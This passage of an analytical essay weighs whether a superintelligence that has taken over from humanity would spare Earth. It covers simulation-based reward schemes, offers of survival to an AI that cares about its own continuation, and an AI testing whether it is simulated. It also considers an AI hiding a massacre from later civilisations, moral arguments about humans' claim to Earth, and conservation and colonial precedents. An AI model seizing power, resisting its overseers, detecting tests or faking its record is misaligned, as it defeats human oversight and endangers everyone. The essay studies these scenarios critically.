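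Matolcsi doesn't want to rely entirely on the AI having a particular decision theory. An AI that has just taken over might not be a perfect reasoner, and might simply consider whether it is probably in a simulation, as many people would. A million simulations that each offer a reward of ten planets would persuade that AI far more than one simulation that offers ten million, though the total reward is the same. This is a good reason to run the simulations, since they would probably use few resources compared with the rewards. But the case for a high q then depends on a guess about how an AI would reason.

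### Whether humans succeed often enough elsewhere

Soares thinks p, the share of branches in which humanity builds a safe superintelligence, may be far smaller than people assume. Giving humanity a 20 percent chance of success doesn't mean believing that it succeeds in 20 percent of the branches that start from today. Someone might be 20 percent sure that an enormous number is prime, but the number is prime either in every branch or in none. Soares suspects that humanity's outcome is similarly settled already, and that we just don't know which way.

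If humanity is going to fail, he says, saving it might take 75 lucky quantum coin flips. Only one branch in about 4 × 10²² would then succeed, and that number is roughly 90 times the number of stars the fastest probes could reach. Even if the survivors offered everything they had, they couldn't secure one star for the humans who failed. Stopping Earth's destruction could exceed their resources at far fewer flips, since 36 would be enough to leave them unable to compensate for even a month's delay.

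Matolcsi finds 75 flips hard to believe, even over five years. A war over Taiwan could halt chip production, or some country could legalise genetic experiments that produced much cleverer researchers. He also argues that Soares's birth depended on quantum chance, so if 75 lucky flips couldn't save humanity, one person's life's work couldn't do much either, and Soares might do more good by buying bednets against malaria.

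Soares replied that people should still try to save the world even if physics has already determined the outcome, because they don't know what the outcome is. He also said that his guess was about the worlds where humanity is in fact doomed, not about all the worlds where his work might matter. This answers the point about bednets, because he can believe that his efforts matter in some worlds and are hopeless in others. But it doesn't show that the number is close to 75, and he said he hadn't thought about the number in detail.

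Matolcsi and Soares both think humans would succeed more often in branches that split off earlier. If history had diverged 50 years ago, different people would have been born, and some of those populations might have handled AI much better. Matolcsi is willing to go back 200 years, because he only needs a civilisation similar enough to have had the same idea. Soares objects that these distant relatives would have a great many lost worlds to rescue besides ours. That needn't be a problem if successes are common too. If one percent of the civilisations succeeded, each of them would have to rescue 99 that failed. At 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its resources per rescue, that would take less than a twenty-millionth of what it has.

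Some commenters wanted to include aliens. Every species that builds AI without knowing how it will turn out could in effect join an insurance pool, in which those who succeed contribute on behalf of those who fail. Soares thinks the contributions would be large because failures would be correlated. If building a safe superintelligence is very hard, it is probably hard for everybody.

### Whether anyone would pay

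The survivors might have better uses for their planets. Soares guesses that one big flourishing universe would be more than twice as good as two small ones, so the trade would be a bad one. Matolcsi replies that not everyone has to agree, because people who remember fearing for their families could contribute from their own share, and he intends to do so. He is scathing about anyone who warns parents that AI will kill their children but wouldn't give up a billionth of the future's resources to prevent it.

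A more practical difficulty is that people can't bind their future selves. One commenter compared the promise to a child's vow to spend all his money on comics and action figures when he grows up. Matolcsi answered that an adult might well keep the vow if it covered only a hundred-millionth of his money. He later weakened his own promise, saying he would support the scheme and help pay for it if no serious new objection appeared. The AI doesn't need certainty here either. If it thinks there is only a 50 percent chance that the survivors will keep the promise, they can compensate by doubling the reward.

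### Rival simulators

Other agents might reward the AI for something other than sparing Earth. Soares asks why simulators would want it to be nice to humans, rather than to be good at pursuing its own goals or to fill the universe with corkscrews. If other simulators would reward it for destroying Earth, those rewards must be subtracted from the left side of the formula. If they cancel q·r completely, the possible rewards give the AI no added reason to spare Earth.

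A victorious AI could also run simulations and reward the copies of its younger self that ignored humans, so that its real younger self would feel safe ignoring them too. Matolcsi thinks humans would outbid it. They want Earth in particular, so some of them would give up ten distant planets to save it. An AI that values every planet equally wouldn't give up more than one planet to gain one.

This is a good answer to an AI that only wants more material, and it also explains why two such AIs would seldom bid against humans by trading with each other. An AI that wants staples has little reason to give a paperclip maker two planets in return for one. The answer doesn't cover agents that have their own special interest in Earth. Matolcsi expects these to be rare, and thinks the descendants of humans would be the most obvious candidates if somebody were simulating Earth just before superintelligence.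 He accepts that an AI might think of many other reasons to simulate us and act on none of them because it had become too unsure what the simulators wanted.

A successful civilisation could not reward every AI that might have defeated humanity. If it takes 100 bits to specify which one did, there are about 10³⁰ possibilities. But each successful civilisation could choose one to reward at random, with each AI as likely to be chosen as it is to arise in reality. An AI that arises in one failed world in a million would then get one reward in a million, so its average reward per failed world would equal a common AI's. This works if the civilisations exist in many branches. If there is only one, nearly every possible AI would go unrewarded, and the scheme would depend on the AI being unsure where it was.

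### Whether the AI could see through the offer or refuse it

Soares expects a superintelligence to know when it has reached the real world, because reality contains far more computing power than any simulation inside it. The AI could test for this by, for example, trying to factor enormous numbers, since the answers are hard to find but easy to check. Matolcsi replies that simulators with the resources of many galaxies could interfere with the AI's senses and even its thoughts, and that they would treat such tests as a breach of the deal.

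The rule against testing creates a timing problem, because the AI has to bind itself and all its successors while the simulators could still fool it. Matolcsi says this would more or less require solving the alignment problem, which its human builders have just failed to do. He would let the AI take as long as it needed. But if it had to become much more intelligent first, it might find out that its world was real before it had made the commitment.

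An AI might also refuse on principle. Giving in to threats encourages more of them, so Soares expects a sensible AI to ignore them. Matolcsi says he is offering a reward, and that even an AI that turned it down would get a server and end up glad to exist. For an AI that cares mainly about its own survival, his offer looks more like a threat. He suggested guaranteeing such an AI's survival if it handed power to a successor loyal to humans, and giving it a 50 percent chance of survival if it only spared Earth and at most 25 percent if it did neither. Commenters pointed out that anyone could exploit an AI that accepted such terms, so it would soon have nothing left. Matolcsi agreed that this part of his proposal would probably fail.

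The AI might not take simulations seriously. Matolcsi notes that some people who are very shrewd about politics would still never give up a real planet for the sake of imaginary observers. He also doubts that the offer would prevent deaths during the takeover, when speed might decide which AI won. An AI that accepted his argument probably wouldn't bomb Papua New Guinea for no reason, but it might bomb the United States if that helped it win.

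### Who would be buying

Soares conceded two points. He admitted that he had misread the proposal in his first objection, since the AI would give up only one planet and keep nearly everything else. He had also claimed that successful civilisations couldn't tell which lost civilisations had really existed, and so would waste resources on imaginary ones. Matolcsi proposed a bet, and persuaded Soares that this was wrong while they were working out the terms. An advanced civilisation could, for example, wait until a real species in its territory was about to release a misaligned AI, and make its offer to that one.

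Soares now thinks the scheme amounts to a sale to aliens. They could introduce themselves to an AI and buy its creators, instead of secretly testing it and paying it two stars for giving up one. He thinks some aliens might do this out of kindness or to honour an insurance deal, but others would want humans for their own purposes. If anyone does pay for us, he expects the result to be weird rather than nice.

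Matolcsi's proposal would reward an AI five times as much for leaving people alone on their planet as for uploading them. But he chose that ratio, and another trading partner might be just as satisfied with uploads. An AI that expected such partners could scan everyone's brain, use Earth as it liked and keep the scans to trade.

### Making a good impression on civilisations met later

A superintelligence that never worried about simulations might still expect to meet other civilisations as it spread through space. If those civilisations could find out how it had treated its creators, they might use this to judge whether it was safe to deal with. Killing humanity would also be irreversible, so an AI unsure what other civilisations would think might prefer to wait.

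A model by the economist Robin Hanson and his colleagues implies that such meetings are fairly likely. They suggest that some civilisations expand very fast, and that we don't see them because they are rare and started recently enough that their light hasn't reached us. The model depends on disputed assumptions about how many unlikely steps it takes for intelligent life to evolve, how long planets stay habitable, and whether humanity appeared at a typical time for a civilisation. Advanced civilisations might also prefer not to expand, or might already be here and keeping quiet.

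The AI wouldn't have to believe the model. If m is the chance that it will meet somebody who cares how it treated humans and can check, and L is the share of its resources it would lose by making a bad impression, then it should spare Earth if m·L is greater than c. With a 1 percent chance of losing a millionth of its resources, m·L is 10⁻⁸, about 22 times Earth's share of the sunlight. Bostrom has suggested that powerful agents elsewhere, which he calls a cosmic host, may already have norms that a new superintelligence would do well to respect. If so, L could be very large.

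Matolcsi thinks the nearest expanding civilisation is probably at least 100 million light years away, because a closer one would already have claimed Earth. The AI would therefore have to be patient enough to look after Earth for tens of millions of years before another civilisation saw it.

Sparing Earth would take few of an AI's resources, which helps the argument about simulations but weakens the one about distant civilisations. A signal shows that an agent is trustworthy only if an untrustworthy one wouldn't send it. If sparing Earth takes less than a billionth of an AI's resources, a ruthless AI that wanted to look good would spare it too, and the aliens would learn very little. They would learn more from an AI that had given humans a galaxy. Destroying Earth might still count against an AI, because the AI would have refused even a small sacrifice.

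As with promises between AIs, this sort of evidence would be unnecessary if the AIs could inspect each other's minds, though each might be reluctant to open its mind to a stranger that could be more powerful. The evidence would also be easy to fake, because the aliens would be relying on the AI's own account of events millions of years earlier. The AI could kill everyone and later produce some contented humans to show to visitors. And if the aliens' own AI had killed its creators, it might not care what had happened to humanity.

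## Whether the human claim to Earth deserves weight on impartial grounds

A superintelligence might spare Earth without expecting a reward, because it thought taking the planet would be wrong. People new to the subject often hope for this, supposing that a mind far better than ours at physics would also be far better at ethics and would see that it shouldn't kill anyone. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, says many people have suggested something like this to him. He guesses that they are wrong but doesn't think anyone can rule it out.

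### Knowing what is right and doing it

Bostrom (2006), in *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence*, wrote that a superintelligence could easily do ethics better than humans, to the extent that ethics is a matter of thinking. But he thought its motives would depend on its designers, so this ability doesn't help if they failed to give it good motives.

Leonard Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* discusses several other philosophers who see a closer connection between intelligence and good goals. Müller and Cannon argue that people can ask whether their goals are sensible, so a superintelligence could too. They think it should notice that making paperclips for ever isn't worthwhile. Railton points to the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence that moral learning and other kinds of learning depend on each other.

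Dung replies that these arguments are about ability, while the orthogonality thesis is about what an agent wants. A superintelligence that wanted only paperclips could write excellent ethics papers. It could also reconsider its goal, but would normally have no reason to change it, because doing so would lead to fewer paperclips.

Humans do seem to change their deepest goals, though. Dung suggests that our real final goals may be drives such as eating and breathing, which we never revise. This isn't very convincing, since people have starved themselves to death for political causes. His better answer is that reinforcement learning, a way of training AI, can make a system good at pursuing almost any score, including a badly chosen one. For example, some game-playing AIs have learned to go round in circles collecting points. Dung accepts that nobody knows whether developers could train a system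 to handle the full range of real-world tasks with such an arbitrary score.

A more ambitious argument, which Dung takes from Haggstrom's later work, combines three claims: objective moral truths exist (moral realism), a superintelligence could discover them, and anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it (moral internalism). If all three are true, a superintelligence would be motivated to do what is right.

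In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 65 percent of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards realism, and 41 percent internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27 percent would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely to reject internalism, so the true figure is probably lower.

Many internalists also make weaker claims. Some say only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither. Others say that stronger motives can outweigh the moral one. This second qualification matters less here than it usually would, because even a faint moral motive might be enough for a patient superintelligence to spare Earth.

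Dung's main reply targets the strongest form of internalism. A professor of ethics might give excellent moral advice but feel no inclination to follow it. A strong internalist would say that the professor isn't sincerely judging that anything is wrong. By the same reasoning, if a superintelligence said that killing was wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, the internalist could conclude only that it hadn't meant what it said, which Dung calls "not comforting."

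A moral realist could insist that such an AI would lack a piece of knowledge and so wouldn't be fully intelligent, but it could still know how to enclose the Sun.

Forethought's MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a similar hope, that ethics alone could lead powerful people to produce a very good future. Most of those people would have to agree about what is good, be right about it and care enough to act on it. The two writers think a very good future is more likely to come from partial agreement combined with trade. A single superintelligence wouldn't need to agree with anyone, but it would still have to be right about what is good and care enough to act on it.

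What is right might still be terrible for humans. Haggstrom imagines a superintelligence discovering that only pleasure minus suffering matters, and that every conscious life contains more suffering than pleasure. It would then try to exterminate all conscious beings. Most people say they are happy, but he sees no reason why evolution couldn't have made them mistaken.

### What supports the human claim

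Suppose a superintelligence acts on moral reasons and has no bias towards humans or machines. The most obvious reason for it to grant humanity's request to keep Earth is that about 8 billion people would lose their lives or homes if it refused. Under nearly every moral theory, this is a reason not to take Earth.

A superintelligence might be able to keep people alive without Earth, however, by uploading them or moving them somewhere else. People who ask for Earth also care about particular places, such as the town they grew up in or the hill where they scattered someone's ashes. A perfect copy of the hill near another star wouldn't be the same hill. An impartial agent can see that losing the original would be bad for the people who love it, even if the agent doesn't love it too.

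Humans can also point out that they were here before the superintelligence. The philosopher John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that people could come to own unclaimed land by working on it, as long as they left enough, and as good, for others. Humans would easily meet this condition if they kept only Earth and left every other planet and star to the superintelligence, unless Earth has something it can't find elsewhere.

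But people have worked only Earth's surface and have never reached the mantle. An impartial agent might also think that arriving first is mostly luck. Bostrom's *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) lists eight conceivable ways of dividing influence among civilisations. One gives more votes to those that came earlier, while others count people, energy, computing operations or power. Bostrom thinks it would be wrong for humans to insist on the one they find fairest if older and more powerful civilisations have already settled on another.

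Self-determination is the best argument for leaving Earth under human direction. Many people would rather govern themselves, and would regard being managed for their own good as a loss, even though a well-meaning superintelligence could probably run hospitals and courts better than people do.

The right to self-government doesn't include a right to harm others, though. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) point out that someone with a powerful enough computer could create conscious minds and torture them without anyone else knowing. They conclude that society must be able to inspect private computers. A superintelligence that agreed could leave humans in charge of almost everything on Earth and still search their computers.

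### Minds that could do more with the same sunlight

Earth's energy could also support other beings, and they might benefit from it much more than humans do. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" that gained more from any sacrifice than its victims lost. He used it to argue against utilitarians, who want to produce as much wellbeing as possible and so seem committed to sacrificing everyone to the monster.

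Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that people could build super-beneficiaries, beings that are superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Because computer hardware is so much faster than neurons, those minds might also think thousands or even millions of times as fast as we do, and fit centuries of experience into one calendar year.

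Digital minds might also enjoy life more than humans do. Evolution made our pleasures weaker than our worst pains because a few moments in a fire can end all chance of having children, while no single meal matters that much. A designer could create pleasures as strong as the worst pain. If wellbeing consists of getting what you want, a designer could also create minds whose desires are very easy to satisfy. Shulman and Bostrom's examples are a mind that wants at least fourteen stars to exist and one that wants somebody to press a particular red button at least once.

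"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" says that a simple utilitarian would have to give everything to super-beneficiaries, minds that gain far more well-being from resources than humans do, and let humanity perish unless it was useful. Humans have another defence if such minds don't exist yet. Some philosophers think morality requires us to make existing people happy but not to create more happy people. On that view, nobody has a duty to create super-beneficiaries, and creating them would be wrong if it harmed people already alive. But the same view implies that we have no reason to protect future generations from climate change, so most people reject its strict form. The view would also stop protecting humanity's claim to Earth if the superintelligence had already filled the solar system with super-beneficiaries.

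Humans might instead claim that every community is entitled to favour its own members, as countries do with welfare payments. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have defended racial oppression in similar terms. They add that if humans may favour those who share their social lives, they could favour an AI assistant or colleague over a stranger on the other side of the world. The principle is even less useful in a request to a superintelligence, because it would also allow the superintelligence to favour its own kind.

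To find a compromise, Shulman and Bostrom compare giving all resources to humans, giving all resources to super-beneficiaries, and giving 99.99 percent to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 percent to humans. A total utilitarian, who adds up all the wellbeing there will ever be, would find the split about 99.99 percent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Shulman and Bostrom think ordinary humans might find it "90+%" as desirable as having everything themselves, because 0.01 percent would still make them astronomically rich.

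In their later paper, Bostrom and Shulman suggest other minimum shares for humans, and say the case for a share gets weaker as the share grows. Here, each share is a portion of the 4.13 billion galaxies that the fastest probes could reach.

| What humans would get | Share of everything in reach | Galaxies |
|---|---|---|
| One quadrillionth for each of 8 billion people | 0.0008% | 33,000 |
| The split in Shulman and Bostrom | 0.01% | 413,000 |
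| A significant fraction for present humanity, such as a tenth | 10% | 413 million |
| Earth and its sunlight | Far less than a billionth of a billionth | Less than a billionth of one star |

These proposals are mainly for people who can still influence what kinds of digital minds exist. Shulman and Bostrom recognize that the hard part is stopping one side from later overriding the other's interests, and they suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that want to protect the arrangement. Humans who had failed to set a superintelligence's goals couldn't do that, but they could still appeal to the moral reasons for compromise, such as the risk of being wrong about ethics.

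Shulman and Bostrom also note that people think it acceptable to support minorities with expensive needs, such as the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British royal family. This helps to show that it would be acceptable for a superintelligence to spare Earth, but humans need the stronger conclusion that refusing would be wrong.

### Sutton's case for succession

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks people should feel positive about handing the world on to AI. In the interview *Richard Sutton*, he told Dwarkesh Patel that succession to AI, or to humans augmented by it, is inevitable. He argued that humanity has no government or consensus that could decide how to run the world, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

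He sees this as one of four great stages of the universe. Dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now producing designed beings. People have children without understanding how intelligence works, but he expects AI designers to understand what they build, and their AIs to design further AIs. He thinks we can choose to regard these AIs as our offspring and be proud of them, or to be horrified because they aren't us. He recommends "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure" in the abstract of a 2026 talk, *The future of AI*.

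Sutton told Patel that people shouldn't feel entitled to a good future just because they were here first. Patel objected that kinship isn't enough to make a successor welcome, since Nazis were human and we would still worry about handing power to a future generation of them.

Sutton's four steps are a forecast, and intelligent beings' tendency to gain power doesn't show that they should have it. AI could also inherit the galaxy without taking Earth. Sutton says it is very important that change be voluntary rather than imposed. People who have asked to keep Earth haven't volunteered to give it up, so his principle seems to support their request, even if the fact that humans were here first doesn't.

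He has put it more harshly elsewhere. *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, from If Anyone Builds It, quotes him asking whether it would be so bad if AIs killed us all, and calling it arrogant to think that our form should last forever.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that they care about minds of every kind and want humanity to build superintelligence one day, but that killing everyone who gets in the way would be a grotesque tragedy even if something good followed. They also doubt that anything good would follow, because a superintelligence might not be conscious and might not want to create other minds that are. Soares imagines one that burns every human and alien child for fuel, then fills galaxies with complicated puppet shows that nobody watches.

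This is a strong reply to anyone who would welcome whatever superintelligence people happen to build first, because Earth's energy can't do more good in the hands of a successor that wastes it. The reply is weaker against a superintelligence that acts morally, since it might fill the universe with happy minds. Humans would then have to rely on the other part of the reply, that killing the people already here is wrong even if their successors flourish.

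### Other animals

If being here first gives a species a claim to Earth, most other species have a stronger claim than humans. Sharks have lived here for more than 400 million years, and our species for about 300,000. Other animals also have an interest in staying alive and avoiding pain, and many depend on particular places more completely than we do.

Most animals would benefit if the superintelligence left Earth its oceans and daylight. Their interests therefore strengthen the case for keeping the planet habitable, but they weaken the case for leaving humans in charge of it. People kill more than 80 billion land animals for food each year, and Shulman and Bostrom say that horrific abuse of animals is widespread. Bostrom and Shulman include helping animals among their aims for a good outcome. An impartial superintelligence might reasonably agree to leave Earth alone only if people closed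 their factory farms.

A superintelligence that simply added up wellbeing might go further. Shulman and Bostrom consider the possibility that small minds produce more wellbeing than large ones for the resources they use. In that case, insects may already have a far greater total capacity for wellbeing than humans do, and it would be odd to put humans in charge. But the same argument could eventually favor tiny digital minds over insects, because they might be more efficient still.

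### Whether asking for very little helps

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers an AI that would turn the reachable universe into hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. He would rather keep the Milky Way as a small preserve for humans and other animals. That would still leave a hundred billion galaxies for hedonium, so he thinks someone could choose this and still give morality great weight.

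Haggstrom objects that the choice affects only the Milky Way, which might contain 10²⁴ thriving beings under Bostrom's plan or 10⁴⁵ even happier ones without it. He argues that the other galaxies can't justify this loss, since what happens there is the same either way, just as a murderer can't excuse himself by pointing to the 7 billion people still alive. Haggstrom admits that he shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve and doesn't know what he would do.

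For a total utilitarian, this objection seems right, and it applies to Earth too. If each digital mind ran on 100 watts, Earth's sunlight could support about 1.7 quadrillion of them, or more than 200,000 for every person alive. A month's delay in reaching the stars would lose far more than leaving Earth to humans would. Because Earth is a tiny fraction of the available resources, asking for it is less wasteful than asking for a galaxy, but a total utilitarian would still refuse.

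The answer could change if the superintelligence was unsure which moral theory was true. Shulman and Bostrom note that some ways of handling moral uncertainty would give everything to super-beneficiaries, even if this was probably a mistake, because so much wellbeing is at stake. They find it more plausible to set something aside for existing humans. If the superintelligence divided its resources among moral theories according to how likely it thought each was, Earth could keep its sunlight as long as theories that protected humans were allotted about a two-billionth of the Sun's output.

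A theory that cared about groups as well as individuals could also be more generous. Suppose it counts the square root of each group's total wellbeing, so that extra wellbeing matters less to a group that already has a lot. If digital minds get k times as much wellbeing from resources as humans do, and x is the human share, it maximises

√(k(1 − x)) + √x

The best human share is x = 1/(1 + k). With k at 1,000, humans get about 0.1 percent, and their share would cover Earth's sunlight until k reached 2.2 billion. This result depends on treating all digital minds as one group. With a million equally efficient groups and k still at 1,000, the human share would fall to about a billionth, only twice the share required for Earth's sunlight.

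A rights theorist would say that you don't have to give away a kidney just because a stranger would gain more from it than you would lose, however many kidneys there are in the world. Similarly, if people have a right to their homes, that right doesn't come from Earth being small. But Earth's smallness makes the right harder to override. Many rights theorists would allow someone to break a right to prevent a great enough disaster, such as the deaths of a quadrillion digital minds. However, a superintelligence with the rest of the Sun's light could hardly claim that those minds would die without Earth's share.

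Rights do less to support a human claim to the whole planet. They clearly cover people's bodies, and plausibly their farms and cities and the air and climate they need to live. It is harder to see why they would cover rock deep under the Pacific, if a superintelligence could mine it without hurting anyone.

A modest request helps most under a contractualist view such as T. M. Scanlon's, which holds that an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject the principles allowing it. Contractualists usually compare one individual's objection with another's, without adding up small complaints from many individuals. A person could object to losing her life or her home. If the superintelligence spread the loss of the sunlight that reaches Earth evenly over everyone else who used the Sun, a mind that would otherwise run for a hundred years would lose about 1.4 seconds. Even if that mind thought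 a million times as fast as a human, it would lose only about 16 days from what felt like a hundred million years.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* argues that Shulman and Bostrom seem to confuse individuals who outweigh humans with groups that do. Rapid copying, the first advantage on their list, creates more minds without giving any of them a stronger claim than a person has, so a contractualist could ignore how many there are. Most contractualists would also see no problem if a month's delay meant that some minds never existed, since those minds would not be there to object.

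This protection differs from what people would get under a contractarian theory, in which the terms depend on what each side could bargain for. Shulman and Bostrom say such theories come perilously close to "might makes right", and humans who could no longer compel a superintelligence would get little from them.

Contractualism could still leave humans unprotected if one being's claim were strong enough. Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-patient" for a being with superhuman moral status, whose interests would count for more than the same interests in a human. If its status were high enough, even 1.4 seconds of its life might outweigh a human death. Philosophers disagree about whether such a being is possible, and some hold that humans already have full moral status, which nothing could exceed.

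## What the treatment of weaker parties shows so far

Moral arguments for leaving Earth to humans only help if a superintelligence acts on them. Nobody has met one, but humans have had power over other species for thousands of years, and some human societies have had power over others. Those cases are some evidence of what happens to a weaker party's territory when a stronger one can take it.

### What people have left to other species

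People protect or otherwise conserve 18.45 percent of the world's land and inland waters and 10.03 percent of its seas, according to August 2026 figures in Protected Planet's *Discover the world's protected and conserved areas*. In 2022, the 196 parties to the UN's biodiversity convention agreed to aim for 30 percent of each by 2030. Common Dreams' *As Biodiversity Summit Begins* quotes UN Secretary-General António Guterres as saying that national commitments would reach only 26 percent of land and 12 percent of the sea, even if every country kept them.

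Some of this protection exists mainly on paper. Protected Planet's 2024 report found that only 8.52 percent of land was both protected and connected, and that 5.7 percent of the ocean was in reserves with a working plan or active management. But the official figures may miss a lot of conservation on land. *Mundo está mais perto da meta de proteger 30% das terras*, an article in the Brazilian magazine Veja, describes a study in *Nature* that puts the share at 26.8 percent. That estimate is extrapolated from 25 countries and territories, and more than a quarter of it is land that could count as conservation areas but that no government has yet recognised as such.

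People have changed most of the rest. The 2022 paper *Circling the drain* reports that humans have altered 70 percent of the land that plants could cover. Livestock production alone takes up over a quarter of the world's land, according to *Livestock–wildlife interactions*. *Circling the drain* also reports that by 2015, domesticated animals made up 76 percent of the total weight of vertebrates, humans 23 percent and wildlife 1 percent, though these figures leave out birds, amphibians and seals.

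Biologists disagree about how much the world's wild animals weigh. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Santini et al*, reject a rival calculation of 55 million tonnes for 158 mammal species. But even that total is only about 4 percent of the 2015 figure for livestock, so the dispute hardly affects the comparison. Estimates for the time before humans spread are much less certain, as *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* points out, so we know today's proportions better than we know how much wildlife has disappeared.

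Most species have nevertheless survived. Biologists have recorded slightly fewer than 700 vertebrate species as extinct, or extinct in the wild, over the last 520 years, which is about 1 percent of the known total. But the wildlife populations that researchers monitor have declined by an average of 73 percent since 1970. The UN Environment Programme's *State of Finance for Nature 2026* (2026) misstates this figure as the share of wildlife populations that have vanished. A species can lose most of its numbers and range and still count as surviving. Roughly the same distinction applies to humanity, which a superintelligence could keep alive without letting it keep Earth.

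### Testing Christiano's millionth

Christiano's case for slight concern relies partly on the claim that humans devote more than a millionth of their resources (about $100 million a year) to what weak agents want. UNEP counts $220 billion of spending in 2023 on what it calls nature-based solutions, about 2,000 times that threshold.

That total is too high, because it includes wastewater treatment and farming, and UNEP recommends such projects largely because they benefit people. UA.News' *COP17 in Yerevan* puts spending on protected and conserved areas alone at about $24 billion a year. Much of this probably pays for tourism, clean water and scenery. But if only one dollar in 240 is spent for the animals' own sake, humans still reach a millionth.

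Even conservation for nature's sake isn't always kind to animals. New Zealand is trying to wipe out its rats, stoats and possums by 2050 to save its native birds. That isn't pseudokindness towards the rats, which presumably want to live. Animal charities come closer to pseudokindness. The RSPCA, which rescues animals in England and Wales, spends more than £100 million a year, which alone exceeds a millionth of the world economy. Many of the animals it rescues are pets, which people like having around, but Christiano's figure still looks right, probably by a wide margin.

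The figure is much less clearly a reason for comfort. UNEP estimates that in 2023, $7.3 trillion went to activities that directly damage nature, over 30 times as much as went to nature-based solutions. This money pays for fuel, power, crops and buildings. Animals lose their homes as a side effect, though hardly anybody spends the money to hurt them. Humans are far kinder than Christiano's argument requires, but they have still taken most of the land.

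One reason is that leaving most of the land to wildlife would have meant giving up farms, and without farms nearly all of us would starve. Sparing Earth would take less than a billionth of the resources a patient superintelligence could reach. People spend $24 billion on protected areas, which is about 240,000 billionths of the world economy. An AI that gave up the same share of its resources would give up far more than sparing Earth requires.

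To spare Earth, an impatient AI would need to be much more generous than humans are. If a month's delay lost it nearly 6 percent of everything, it would have to give up more than 200 times the share that humans spend on protected areas. UA.News reports that these areas need $100 billion to $180 billion a year. That is less than 0.2 percent of the world economy, yet they get at most about a quarter of what they need.

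People also tend to protect land that they don't much want. In the countries that the *Nature* study sampled, polar and alpine regions had the most conservation, while 51 of about 173 ecological regions had less than a tenth of their area conserved, according to Veja. The world's largest national park, in northeast Greenland, is mostly ice and accounts for about 4 percent of all the protected land on Earth. A superintelligence that had already spread across the galaxy might want Earth as little as people want northeast Greenland, but one that had just started here would be more likely to want to build on it.

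The evidence is mixed on whether a party leaves more to others as it gets richer. More than 50 countries and territories report that they already conserve at least 30 percent of their land, according to Campaign for Nature's *30x30 Global Assessment 2026* (2026), and they aren't just the rich ones. Latin America has reached 29 percent, well above the world average, without being especially wealthy. Having a lot of forest not yet farmed probably matters more than wealth.

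Protection is weakest where it needs several parties to agree. The high seas belong to no country and make up over 60 percent of the ocean's surface, but only 1.66 percent of that area has any protection, according to the International Union for Conservation of Nature. Several AIs that each slightly preferred to spare Earth could also have trouble protecting it if none had the authority to stop the others.

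A reserve can also fail because of what happens outside it. The CBD Secretariat's *Summary, conclusions and key messages of the global review of collective progress* (July 2026) found that countries were particularly far behind on the targets for addressing the causes of biodiversity loss. Australia has protected the Great Barrier Reef as a marine park since 1975, but warm seas have repeatedly bleached its coral. Similarly, a superintelligence could leave Earth's surface alone but still overheat it with waste heat from the collectors around the Sun.

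The animals that humans find most useful, such as cattle and chickens, have done well only in numbers. They have almost no control over where or how they live. This supports Nesov's view that humans would be better off if a superintelligence had no use for them, provided it kept them around.

### North Sentinel Island

Humans have sometimes left weaker humans alone. North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal, belongs to India and covers about 60 square kilometres. Outsiders can't speak the islanders' language, but the islanders have made their wishes fairly clear by firing arrows at visitors. Indian officials spent decades trying to win them over with coconuts and other gifts, but stopped in the 1990s. India now forbids anyone to approach the island and patrols the waters around it.

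In 2018, the people of North Sentinel Island killed John Allen Chau, an American missionary who had landed there illegally. Indian police arrested the fishermen who had taken him and left the islanders alone. In 2025, another American went ashore briefly and left a can of Diet Coke, and the police arrested him.

North Sentinel Island is about as close as any real case comes to what humans would be asking for. The islanders can kill a missionary with arrows, but they couldn't stop the Indian navy. They keep their home and run it themselves because India, a much stronger party, lets them.

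India gives up very little by doing so. The island is about one part in 55,000 of its land, reefs make it hard to reach, and nobody is known to want anything there. India wants much more from Great Nicobar, an island in the same territory that lies close to one of the world's busiest shipping lanes. In 2022 the government approved a port, an airport and a town there, although the Shompen, another largely isolated people, live in its forests. Officials say the project won't displace them, but critics fear newcomers will bring disease and destroy the forest.

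India's restraint also reflects what its officials know about earlier contact in the Andaman Islands. After the British founded a settlement there in 1858, disease and violence reduced the neighbouring Great Andamanese from several thousand people to a few dozen. North Sentinel is famous partly because it is an exception, and treating it as typical would leave out the peoples who lost their land.

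To protect the islanders, India has to leave them alone and also keep out missionaries, poachers and tourists. A superintelligence that spared Earth might likewise have to restrain other AIs. But India answers to courts, voters and foreign opinion, and could face trouble from all of them if it seized the island. A superintelligence that nobody could compel would have only its own reasons for restraint.

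### Native American land

The United States made much more explicit promises to Native nations. It ratified about 370 treaties with them between 1778 and 1871 and broke many of them. Today it holds about 56 million acres in trust for tribes and their members, roughly 2.5 percent of the country. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the broken treaties as an example of what happens once the stronger side has nothing to fear, though other conditions had changed too.

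In the 1868 Treaty of Fort Laramie, the United States reserved the Black Hills of South Dakota for the Sioux and agreed that no part of the reservation could be ceded unless three-quarters of the adult men signed. An army expedition found gold in the hills in 1874, and in 1877 Congress took them with signatures from only about a tenth of the men. The promise had been easy to make when few Americans wanted the land. A superintelligence might also agree to leave Earth alone and later find a use for it.

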